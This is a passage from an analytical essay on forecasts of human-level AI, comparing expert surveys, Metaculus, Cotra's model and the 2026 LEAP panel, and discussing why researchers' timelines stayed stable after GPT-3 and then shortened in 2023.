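- hold a conversation well enough to pass a Turing test like that of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on Winograd puzzles, which involve working out what a pronoun refers to
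- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

A typical college-educated person could easily meet all four conditions, according to the question's author. A system that met them might still be unable to do most jobs, so people should expect it long before HLMI. The harder question comes closer to HLMI because it includes a robotic requirement, but it is also a short list of tests.

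Forecasts of transformative AI are harder to compare with forecasts of HLMI. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra described transformative AI as AI that makes the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. That means growth of about 32% a year instead of about 3%. Cotra considered HLMI the stricter condition because machines could speed up growth by working alongside people without being better at every task. But growth also depends on businesses using the technology, while respondents to the HLMI question were told to ignore adoption. Someone who expects slow adoption could therefore forecast a later date for transformative AI than for HLMI.

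Some of the disagreement over dates remains even when forecasters use the same definition. Cotra built a model that estimates when the computing power to train a transformative system will become affordable. With her 2020 inputs, it gave about a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2050. When the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of those inputs with the superforecasters' estimates, the chance fell to about 20%, and the median date became roughly 2080. The target and most of the model stayed the same, so the difference came from the two sides' beliefs about the replaced inputs.

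A difference in difficulty can explain why one group's date is earlier than another's but, if both definitions stay fixed, not by itself why the gap grows. When people become more optimistic about progress, their forecasts for easier targets should, if anything, move by fewer years. Suppose someone expects one event in 20 years and a harder one in 40, then decides that progress will be 25% faster. The waits fall to 16 and 32 years, so the forecast for the easier event moves four years and the forecast for the harder one moves eight. The forecast for Metaculus's easier question instead moved about 15 years between October 2021 and April 2022.

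That argument assumes that progress speeds up evenly across tasks. Between 2020 and 2022 the most visible advances were in language and pictures, and three of the four tests in the easier question involve conversation, text or school mathematics. A forecaster could reasonably bring that date forward without changing their view of when a machine will be able to rewire a house. The surveyed researchers moved their forecasts for a bestseller and for publishable theorems to much earlier dates, while their HLMI forecast barely changed. Uneven progress explains less about the harder Metaculus question, where the forecast date also moved more than ten years earlier even though the question includes a robotics requirement.

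Cotra's definition changed. At first she pictured a system able to do almost everything remote workers do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine learning research would be enough, since the resulting systems could help automate the rest. She listed this lower bar first among the main reasons for her earlier date. Some of the ten-year shift in her date therefore reflects a change in what she was forecasting, but it is unclear how much.

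### Different ways of collecting forecasts

Metaculus users choose to take part and can revise their forecasts whenever they like. According to the World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023), most are not AI experts, but they work at making good forecasts and get feedback on their accuracy. That feedback could only come from questions other than AGI. A conference author received an email, spent about 15 minutes on a long questionnaire, and usually had no earlier forecast of their own to update.

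The site also gives more weight to recent predictions. On a question with about 300 forecasters, roughly 18 new predictions can shift the combined date substantially. In the 2022 survey, 18 people are about 4% of the 461 whose answers were used for the HLMI forecast. If all 18 had switched from 0% to 100% for HLMI by 2060, the average would have risen by four percentage points, enough to move the date by about four years.

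Newcomers can therefore move a Metaculus date even when existing users keep their views. Around the April 2022 drop, the number of people forecasting on the easier question rose from 284 to 354 in a month. The reply to Gaensbauer warned readers to allow for this. Without separate figures for old and new users, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from people changing their minds.

Frequent updates also reveal swings that occasional surveys miss. Someone who polled Metaculus users only in August 2020 and April 2022 would have found a date of about 2032 both times and might have concluded that their views were stable. The conference surveys could have missed a similar swing between 2019 and 2022. Fast-moving forecasts can reverse direction, too. The forecast for the easier question was January 2026 when The Decoder reported on it in 2023, but it had moved later, to October 2027, by late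 October 2025, according to Anthony's question page.

Safety researchers such as Cotra also differ from conference authors in that thinking about when advanced AI will arrive is part of their work, and people who expect it soon have more reason to choose such work. This could explain why their dates were already earlier in 2020, but it would not explain a later change in those dates if the group's members stayed the same.

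These groups also influence one another. Alexander noted that many people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, and worried that a few persuasive members of that community might have set off the April drop. Cotra also published her forecasts on LessWrong, so her update and the Metaculus drop are not independent signs that the evidence called for earlier dates.

### How much of the contrast survives

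A shift as large as Cotra's would have been larger than the sampling error in the conference surveys, so the respondents' combined date clearly did not move that far between 2016 and 2022.

The period after GPT-3 is harder to compare, because the forecasts that moved start in 2020, while the conference survey with the same wording dates from 2016. If the 2019 date is roughly corrected to about 2070, the conference authors' date became about ten years earlier between 2019 and 2022, the same shift Cotra made in two years. That correction is very uncertain, and without it their date did not move after 2019.

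80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five types of expert forecasts, concludes that every group shortened its estimates in recent years. The conference authors' estimates became clearly shorter only in the 2023 survey. Up to mid-2022, the best evidence of large movements comes from Metaculus users and safety researchers, two overlapping groups that follow AI forecasts unusually closely. The conference authors probably did move less than these groups, though the difference is smaller than the headline dates suggest. There is no comparable evidence that skilled forecasters in general had moved, and the superforecasters in the tournament were at least as cautious as the conference authors.

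## Why did researchers not shorten their forecasts after GPT-3?

None of the survey reports explains why conference authors still forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for about 2060 two years after GPT-3 appeared. At least five explanations are plausible. Some are based on opinions that researchers have stated in surveys or reports, and others only on dates and patterns in the answers, but in every case the link to the unchanged forecast is an inference.

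| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers doubted that scaling would be enough | Better language models change forecasts for language tasks, but hardly change the HLMI date | Published opinions, inferred link |
| Many had given the question little thought | People give similar answers each time, whatever the news | Published self-reports, inferred link |
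| Progress was about as fast as expected | The date stays where it was or slips slightly | Inference from the survey data |
| Few had used the best models | People who worked closely with language models give earlier dates | Inference from release dates |
| Researchers avoided bold predictions | People are more cautious in public than in confidential answers | Published testimony, inferred link |

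The surveys could have missed a shift of a few years, so only the lack of a large shift needs explaining.

### Doubts about scaling

GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger. Researchers had good reason to shorten their forecasts if they thought more growth of this kind would lead to general intelligence, but not if they thought it would lead to more fluent text and little else.

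The best evidence on which view was more common comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language models. It ran in May and June 2022, at nearly the same time as the AI Impacts survey, which opened on 12 June. The NLP researchers rated their agreement with a series of statements on a four-point scale with no neutral option, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

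Only 17% of respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. On average, they had guessed that 47% would agree, the largest gap between guess and result on any question. 72% also thought the field focused too much on scale. About half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure (50%) or strong built-in assumptions designed by experts (51%), neither of which GPT-3 had.

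The sample was not very representative. Michael and colleagues analysed responses from the 327 people, out of 480 who completed the survey, who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues. They were about 5% of everyone who qualified. Many had heard about the survey on Twitter. People in the United States made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the members of the field's main association, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of the sample and 26% of the members.

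Still, the regional bias would have to be very large to overturn the result. If 40% of researchers in Asia and the Pacific accepted the statement about scaling, compared with 15% of everyone else, the sample would show 17% agreement, as it did. Correcting the regional mix would raise that figure only to about 22%.

A bigger difficulty is that the statement was about language problems, not HLMI. It was also so strong that someone could reject it while believing that larger models would solve most of those problems. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which respondents could define as they liked. Even if that group included everyone who agreed with the statement about scaling, about 40% of the sample saw large models as significant progress towards AGI but not as sufficient even for NLP.

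People with this mixed view should have moved their dates a little, but perhaps not enough to notice. For example, a researcher might give scaling a 10% chance of being enough. She thinks HLMI is 95% likely by 2060 if scaling is enough and 45% likely if it isn't, so her overall chance of HLMI by 2060 is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%. After seeing GPT-3, she doubles the chance that scaling is enough to 20%, which raises her overall chance to 55%. On a curve as flat as the survey's combined forecast, those five points would bring forward the date by which she thinks HLMI is 50% likely by five or six years. Even if every respondent had reacted like this, the change would have been within the margin of error.

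The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 thought cheaper computing had been very important to AI progress. When asked to imagine that the cost of computing had recently fallen by a factor of five instead of 20, the median respondent thought AI would have made 60% less progress. The median answer was 50% less if algorithms had improved half as much, and 25% less if there had been half as much research effort. This doesn't mean respondents thought cheaper computing would be enough in the future. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people misunderstood these questions, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%.

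Doubts about scaling were still common three years later. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The association also surveyed its wider community, and 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

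The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, two thirds of them academics, but they could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered questions on reasoning and 31% answered questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% estimated that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would make up at least half of what is needed for human-level reasoning.

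The AAAI result shows that doubts about scaling were common, but it also makes those doubts a less complete explanation for why forecasts barely moved. Researchers who published at the conferences had already moved their HLMI date to 2047 in 2023. If most of them still shared these doubts, the doubts did not prevent a large change in their forecasts. The comparison is loose because AAAI covers all of AI rather than mainly machine learning, and the HLMI surveys did not include the same question about scaling.

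AI has since advanced much faster than these doubts would suggest. In mathematics, Todd reports that OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Developers got this far partly by making models larger, but they also trained them on human feedback and taught them to reason at length, so a doubter could argue that new methods were needed. Even if the doubts were mistaken, they could have kept researchers from shortening their forecasts in 2022.

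### Little thought

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI would be developed:

| Amount of thought | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very little | 6% |
| A little | 27% |
| A moderate amount | 28% |
| A lot | 31% |
| A great deal | 8% |

A third of these researchers had hardly considered the question before they received the survey. In 2023, 7.6% had thought about it a great deal, almost the same share as in 2016. People without a settled view may write down a number that feels reasonable, and that number need not change when a new language model comes out.

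The answers show some signs of haste. In 2022, 38 of the 711 people whose forecasts Grace and colleagues checked had given at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, even though the chance that an event has happened by a given year can't be lower for a later year. The 2016 medians for HLMI were also suspiciously round, at 15, 40 and 100 years. Someone who thinks in steps of ten years may give the same answer even after changing her mind slightly.

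If all respondents had given a stock answer such as "about 40 years" in both surveys, the forecast date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. It did not, so stock answers can't explain the forecasts of the whole sample, though they could explain those of some respondents.

Suppose a third of the respondents gave the same number of years until human-level AI in both surveys, which made their predicted dates six years later. For the average date to be one year earlier, the other two thirds would have had to move theirs about four and a half years earlier. This simplifies the surveys, which averaged whole probability curves and mostly reached different people each time. But it shows how answers given without much thought could hide modestly shorter forecasts among researchers who had followed the news.

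Respondents could also have repeated a stock date rather than a stock number of years. Newspapers reported the 2016 result widely, and someone who vaguely remembered that experts expected human-level AI around 2060 might have given a similar answer in 2022. This would produce the pattern in the surveys, but there is no direct evidence for it.

Researchers' own reports don't support the claim that most of them had barely thought about the question. In 2016, 39% said they had thought about it a lot or a great deal, and 33% said a little or very little. By 2023, respondents had changed their forecasts a lot, even though the share who had thought a great deal about the timing was no larger. People with weak opinions may be especially easy to sway once a piece of news is prominent enough, so if lack of thought mattered in 2022, it was probably because GPT-3 had not made enough of an impression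 on them.

A better test would compare how forecasts changed between 2016 and 2022 among people who had thought a lot about HLMI and people who had thought little about it. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

### Progress as expected

Progress in AI should change a forecaster's date only if it was faster or slower than she expected. Someone who expected HLMI in 2061 must have expected AI to improve a great deal by 2022. If it improved by about that much, her date should have stayed the same, which is close to what the surveys found.

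By early 2022, AI had met about as many milestones as the 2016 respondents had expected, which is also consistent with the small change in forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Faster progress than expected in writing and programming would not necessarily make HLMI arrive sooner if robotics fell behind.

Respondents' own impressions of the pace of research provide further evidence. In each of its surveys, Grace's team asked people whether the area of AI they had worked in longest had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it:

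| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster in the second half | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| Faster in the first half | 10% | 18% | 17% |

Most respondents in every survey thought that progress had been faster in the second half of their time working in their area than in the first, but the share was smallest in 2022. The typical respondent had worked in their area for about five years, so for someone answering in mid-2022, the second half began around the end of 2019, a few months before GPT-3 came out. Their answer therefore happened to compare the years just before GPT-3 with those just after it.

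This suggests that many researchers did not see a sudden change of pace after 2020. But the question was about their own area, so a robotics specialist could have been amazed by GPT-3 and still truthfully answered that robotics had slowed down.

It is also unclear whose expectations progress would have matched. Most 2022 respondents had not taken part in 2016, and many had probably not started their careers by then, so they had no earlier forecast to compare with events. At most, they could have concluded from the whole record of AI research, as others had six years earlier, that HLMI was likely around 2060.

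Some senior researchers remember the period differently. The ethics and safety chapter of the AAAI panel's report says that developers now guide their models' behaviour partly by writing instructions in ordinary English, such as a request to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. It says most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier. This recollection may exaggerate the surprise, and it covers the years up to 2025, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that language models developed much as everyone had expected.

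This explanation also assumes that researchers checked AI's progress against their expectations and updated their HLMI date accordingly. If they had, their forecasts for individual milestones should have been related to their forecasts for HLMI, but in 2019 there was no sign of this. Progress may have been close to the forecasts on average, but that may not be why the HLMI date stayed the same.

### Little contact with the best models

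Some researchers may have read about GPT-3 without using it. OpenAI first offered the model in June 2020 through an interface for programmers, who had to join a waiting list. It dropped the list in November 2021, about seven months before AI Impacts began its 2022 survey. When the survey began, Google had announced PaLM but had not released it to the public, and ChatGPT, which anyone could use for free in a web browser, did not exist yet.

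Many authors at NeurIPS and ICML work on subjects far from language models. Grace and colleagues found that the highly cited respondents to their 2016 survey included researchers in statistics, theoretical computer science and neuroscience. A theorist in 2022 had no particular need to test GPT-3.

Respondents in 2022 may not have known what AI could already do, since they gave future dates for writing simple Python programs and winning at poker. But some may have assumed that the survey would not include tasks AI had already mastered.

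Contact with language models did not make most specialists believe in scaling. NLP researchers worked closest to GPT-3, and their field's papers discussed it constantly, yet only 17% of those Michael and colleagues surveyed thought that scaling would solve practically every important language problem. They may still have been more optimistic than vision researchers or theorists, whom the survey did not cover.

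In the NLP sample, 61% of researchers in the United States thought that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe. American researchers may have had more contact with the companies that built the largest models. They may also have had different training or a different idea of what "understand" means.

Researchers also did not need to use a language model to change their forecasts. Before GPT-3 existed, survey respondents had already come to expect an AI-written bestseller decades sooner. Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute this change to published advances in language processing. Reading about new models may therefore have been enough to change researchers' expectations for AI writing, but not their expectations for AI in other areas.

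No published survey seems to record which respondents had tried GPT-3, so this explanation remains an inference from the timing.

### Professional caution

AI researchers have reasons to avoid bold predictions. The field has been through several "winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. According to AAAI, the AI community learned from these winters to be careful and not speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over the speculating. Before the recent successes of neural networks, many machine learning researchers avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence" and preferred to stress its basis in statistics.

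This is direct testimony from experienced researchers about the culture of their field, but not evidence about how people answered the surveys. A little evidence suggests that the memory of past winters still affected expectations in 2022. In the NLP survey, 30% expected funding and jobs in their field to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 62% within 30 years. Grace and colleagues also found that 59% of the conference authors they asked in 2022 attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers who hear many exaggerated claims about their field may become suspicious of accurate ones too.

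Researchers might have privately expected HLMI sooner but given a later date to avoid seeming to hype their field. This seems unlikely, because the surveys were confidential. AI Impacts thanked many of its 2022 participants by name but did not publish who had given which forecast, so nobody risked their reputation by giving an early date. The answers weren't particularly cautious either. In the combined 2022 forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that its long-run effects would be as bad as human extinction.

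More plausibly, the culture discouraged researchers from thinking at all about when human-level AI would arrive. A young researcher has little reason to form a careful opinion on this if colleagues regard talk of human-level AI as unserious. Professional caution would then be one reason researchers had thought little about the question, not a separate explanation.

Neither version easily explains why the forecasts barely moved. A habit of adding ten years to every forecast would make the dates too late in both 2016 and 2022, but it would not hide a change between them. Caution would hide a change only if researchers had become more cautious over those six years, and there is no evidence that they did.

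Researchers may also have kept their forecasts close to what they believed their colleagues thought. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% answered "a lot", while 44% answered "not much". Since individual forecasts ranged from a few years to never, some of these people must have badly misjudged how far their views were from the typical one. But respondents to the NLP survey thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed in scaling, far more than actually did. Those who believed in it therefore had little reason to feel isolated, which suggests that social pressure did not simply favour late dates.

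### Researchers who changed their minds in 2023

Some well-known researchers later said they had shortened their forecasts. In spring 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further off, but no longer did. Counted from 2023, 30 to 50 years gives a range of 2053 to 2073, which is quite close to the surveys' date.

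In interviews that spring, Hinton's reasons were mainly about how artificial networks learn, not about any one test or product. He had long assumed that making these networks more like the brain would improve them. He now suspected that they already had a better way of learning than the brain, because they could store far more knowledge than a person in far fewer connections. Identical copies of a network could also learn different things and share the results immediately, which people can't do.

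Hinton also said he was impressed that PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, two months before the AI Impacts survey began, and Hinton worked at Google at the time. He could have known about some of the strongest evidence for a year before he announced that he had changed his mind, so lack of access is a poor explanation for his earlier view.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, described a similar change. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within years or a few decades. He has said that he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out. He has also written that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work might do great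 harm. Although this concerns AI's risks more than its timing, researchers who avoid thinking about the risks may well avoid thinking about how soon human-level AI could arrive.

ChatGPT was based on a descendant of GPT-3, so Bengio's account somewhat supports the idea that using a model, or seeing millions of others use it, can persuade people in a way that a research paper doesn't. Neither he nor Hinton said he had expected language models' progress all along.

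LeCun did not shorten his forecast even after ChatGPT, because he doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI. He continued to argue that they lack an understanding of the physical world and that different methods would be needed.

These accounts are useful because the surveys rarely record people's reasons. But Hinton and Bengio attracted attention because they had changed their minds, and they were describing their earlier beliefs from memory. They were also far more senior than most respondents, so their reasons may not have been typical.

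### Which explanations fit together

Several of the explanations reinforce one another. Researchers who had never used GPT-3 could more easily doubt that larger versions of it would lead to HLMI. Those who doubted this could accept that language models had improved remarkably and still think that overall progress towards HLMI was on schedule, because they expected the main obstacles to lie elsewhere. A professional culture that discouraged speculation would also have left more researchers without a considered forecast.

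Other explanations can't both be true of the same person. If a researcher had followed AI closely and found its progress about as fast as expected, she had not missed what the best models could do or given a quick answer without considering the news. If she had secretly shortened her forecast but reported a later date out of caution, her belief had changed, so the explanations for why beliefs stayed the same don't apply to her.

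Competing explanations may each be true of some of the hundreds of respondents. Some may have judged that AI was progressing as they had expected, others may never have tried GPT-3, and others may have written "40 years" without much thought. The published results do not show how many respondents fit each explanation.

The explanations also differ in what should have changed researchers' minds. Those who had missed the progress of language models, or had not thought about it, should have shortened their forecasts once ChatGPT made it hard to ignore. Those who thought progress was on schedule should have done so only if it then sped up, and those who doubted scaling only if newer models overcame the weaknesses they had in mind.

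## What does the drop of 2023 show about the earlier stability?

In the fourteen months between the 2022 survey and October 2023, researchers' combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six years. Any explanation of the earlier stability must therefore allow for a large shift soon afterwards.

### The same question, a much larger sample

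Grace's team ran the new survey from 5 to 24 October 2023. They wrote to NeurIPS and ICML authors and also to people who had published in 2022 at ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They invited every author they could reach, rather than a random half as in the 2022 survey. About 18,500 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people responded (15%), nearly four times as many as the year before. A $50 offer had substantially raised the response rate in a pilot with two groups of about a thousand researchers each, so the team extended it to everyone.

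The wording of the HLMI question did not change, and the 2023 forecast is based on 1,714 answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the main differences from 2022, which include some new questions and a few changes to the question order. Question order can affect forecasts, but a small rearrangement is unlikely to have moved this one by 13 years.

To check whether the drop was more than chance, Grace and colleagues applied Yuen's test to the respondents who had named years. The test discards an equal share of the highest and lowest answers in each group and compares the averages of the rest, which is useful here because a few people answer in thousands of years. The average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (*p* = .0001), with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. A little over a year of that drop is the time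 that passed between the surveys, so even at the low end of the interval, the forecast date moved about six years earlier. Grace and colleagues report no such test for the respondents who named probabilities, but the combined wait in that half of the sample also fell by 12 years.

The venues added in 2023 don't explain the drop. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their HLMI date was within about three months of the other participants' date. For most individual tasks, the gap was less than half a year. The largest gap was about six years, for full automation of labor (FAOL), where the forecast had fallen by 48 years.

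Still, the contrast between one year of movement and thirteen may exaggerate how sudden the change was, because the 2022 date has a margin of error of three to four years. If the true date that summer was 2056, for example, the forecast would have moved by five years between 2016 and 2022 and by another nine by October 2023. Most of the shift would still have come after mid-2022.

### Which explanations fit the drop?

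The drop is further evidence against the idea that researchers give the same comfortable number of years in every survey. If they did, the 2023 date would have been about 2060 or 2061. The drop also weakens the claim that the questionnaire was too crude to detect a change of view, because the forecast shifted by a large and statistically clear amount in 2023 under the same demanding definition, two answer formats and averaging of curves.

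Sampling error could still have hidden a small shift between 2016 and 2022, and nothing in the 2023 answers can recover it.

The drop has less clear implications for the explanation that progress up to 2022 was about as fast as researchers had expected. If that was why they kept their date, many of them must have decided within the next fourteen months that progress was ahead of schedule. Their forecasts for 32 nearer milestones seem at first to contradict this, because those dates moved only one year earlier on average.

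However, near dates can move much less. The wait for HLMI fell by 35%, from 37 years to 24. The same cut shortens a ten-year wait to 6.5 years and, since more than a year had passed between the surveys, moves the date a little over two years earlier. For a milestone five years away, it moves the date by only about half a year. Respondents in 2023 placed all but six of 39 tasks within ten years, so an average shift of one year isn't far from what one would expect if they thought everything would simply happen faster.

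The changes were not uniform, though, as these results from the respondents who named years show:

| Event | Fall in the average wait for a 50% chance, 2022 to 2023 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL | 37.5 years | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| Automating the job of AI researcher | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| HLMI | 12.5 years | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Writing a *New York Times* bestseller | 6.1 years | 2.4 to 9.7 |
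| Automating the job of surgeon | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Automating the job of retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Proving publishable theorems | −0.1 years | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Automating the job of truck driver | −0.1 years | −2.7 to 2.4 |

In 2023, respondents expected automated AI research and AI-written fiction much sooner than they had in 2022. They thought self-driving trucks were still the same number of years away, so the expected date for trucks moved about a year later.

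### Better models or more attention?

AI models improved between the two surveys, above all with GPT-4 in March 2023, and AI also became front-page news. Hundreds of millions of people heard about ChatGPT. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and in May many well-known researchers signed a Center for AI Safety statement about the risk of extinction. Either the models or the publicity could have shortened the forecasts, but their effects are hard to separate because so much of the publicity was about the models.

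The pattern across tasks slightly supports the models as an explanation for the drop. The average predicted wait fell significantly for seven of the 32 tasks, and five of those involve language or speech: translating speech with the help of subtitled films, transcribing speech, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions that have no settled answer, and writing a bestseller. Chance alone would produce one or two significant changes among 32 tests. But the bestseller was the only one for which the wait fell by clearly more than the time between the surveys, and a researcher who had only read about ChatGPT in a newspaper would probably have become more optimistic about AI writing too.

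The open letters don't seem to have persuaded respondents of their main message. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the average probability fell from 14% to 9%. The letters could have made researchers expect HLMI sooner without making them more worried about it, but that would be an odd effect for a warning to have.

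Metaculus users had followed AI closely before ChatGPT, so they had less to learn from the publicity. In October 2022, their forecast for the site's harder question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2040. Grace and colleagues cite a January 2023 review that put it at 2039, so it hardly changed in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, and these users apparently learned little from it. If ChatGPT changed the surveyed researchers' forecasts, it may have done so mainly by making them notice progress that others had already taken into account. However, GPT-4 was not out yet in January 2023, and it could account for much of the researchers' shift.

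Better evidence may be available, because Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest and put the anonymized data online. Language specialists knew what the models could do before the public did, so if publicity was the main cause of the drop, their dates should have moved less than those of theorists or roboticists. In a future survey, the team could show a random half of respondents recent test results before asking about HLMI. Repeating the survey would also help. If the date moved back towards 2060 after the excitement died down, that would suggest publicity had caused the drop, since the models would still have the same abilities.

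### No published HLMI date since 2023

AI Impacts ran a survey in 2024 that could have started such a series, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon". More than a year later, the group does not appear to have published an HLMI date from it. Todd quotes a December 2024 forecast for famous open problems in mathematics that seems to come from this survey, but it is weak evidence about HLMI because the two kinds of forecast have moved separately before.

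Other recent surveys of researchers don't provide comparable forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. The AAAI survey asked whether scaling up current methods would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but that is an opinion about policy.

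### An expert panel in 2026

The closest thing to a continuing record is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since summer 2025. It regularly surveys a standing group whose makeup differs from that of the conference authors. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in that round. Only 63 were computer scientists, while 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. LEAP also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

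The panelists gave dates for AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
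- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote on the same page describes the target differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Neither description requires the system to have a body, so the target is easier than HLMI in that respect.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

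These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 to account for this gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% around 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it puts the panel's date for AGI without physical skills about ten years later than the 2047 date that researchers gave in 2023 for machines that can do every task.

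That doesn't show that experts' forecasts have moved back towards 2060. Most of the LEAP experts are not machine learning researchers, and they had never given an AGI date before, so nobody knows whether theirs has moved earlier or later. Their question also requires a product on the market, while HLMI requires only that the machines could be built. And they were forecasting when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which can be later than the arrival itself.

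### Forecasting a vote

Critics had already objected to questions about the panel's future opinions. In the first LEAP round, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The experts then estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute reported the result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance that the world would most resemble that scenario.

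The blogger titotal explained why these are different quantities. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognize it if it happens, and 20% to think it happened even if it didn't. She should then predict a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Recovering the 23% from her answer would require knowing how she expects her colleagues to judge. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too.

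The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question, since people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote by the panel provides a result to score the forecasts against. It also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point. The obvious remedy is to ask for the plain probability as well, which titotal also recommends.

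In the comments, the forum user who had first noticed the problem objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Someone who expects less than that has no scenario to choose, and such an ambitious minimum may bias everyone's answers towards faster progress.

The 2026 AGI question has the same weakness as the scenario question. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks most colleagues will dispute its arrival for another five years should answer 2050. The experts' date may therefore be late partly because they expect arguments about what counts as AGI.

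### Do broad groups of experts still move more slowly?

LEAP has so far repeated one long-range question, about how much AI will matter by 2040. Respondents answer on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06. It rose about twice as much among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, and less among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25.

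The same people answered both times, so these movements can't be due to a change in who responded, whereas movements in the conference surveys might be. But superforecasters started lower than the experts and were still slightly lower at the end, so they may have been catching up. Most individuals barely moved, with 74% staying within one level of their first answer.

Superforecasters also seem to have begun to expect faster progress than experts on some shorter-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on answers from late 2025, reports that experts usually expected more progress when the two groups disagreed. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert expected this by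 2030.

After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The 2026 answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2047. The new target leaves out physical work, which must explain part of the difference, and the two groups may share few members. Even so, skilled forecasters as a group appear to have shortened their timelines considerably after 2022, as the surveyed researchers had by 2023.

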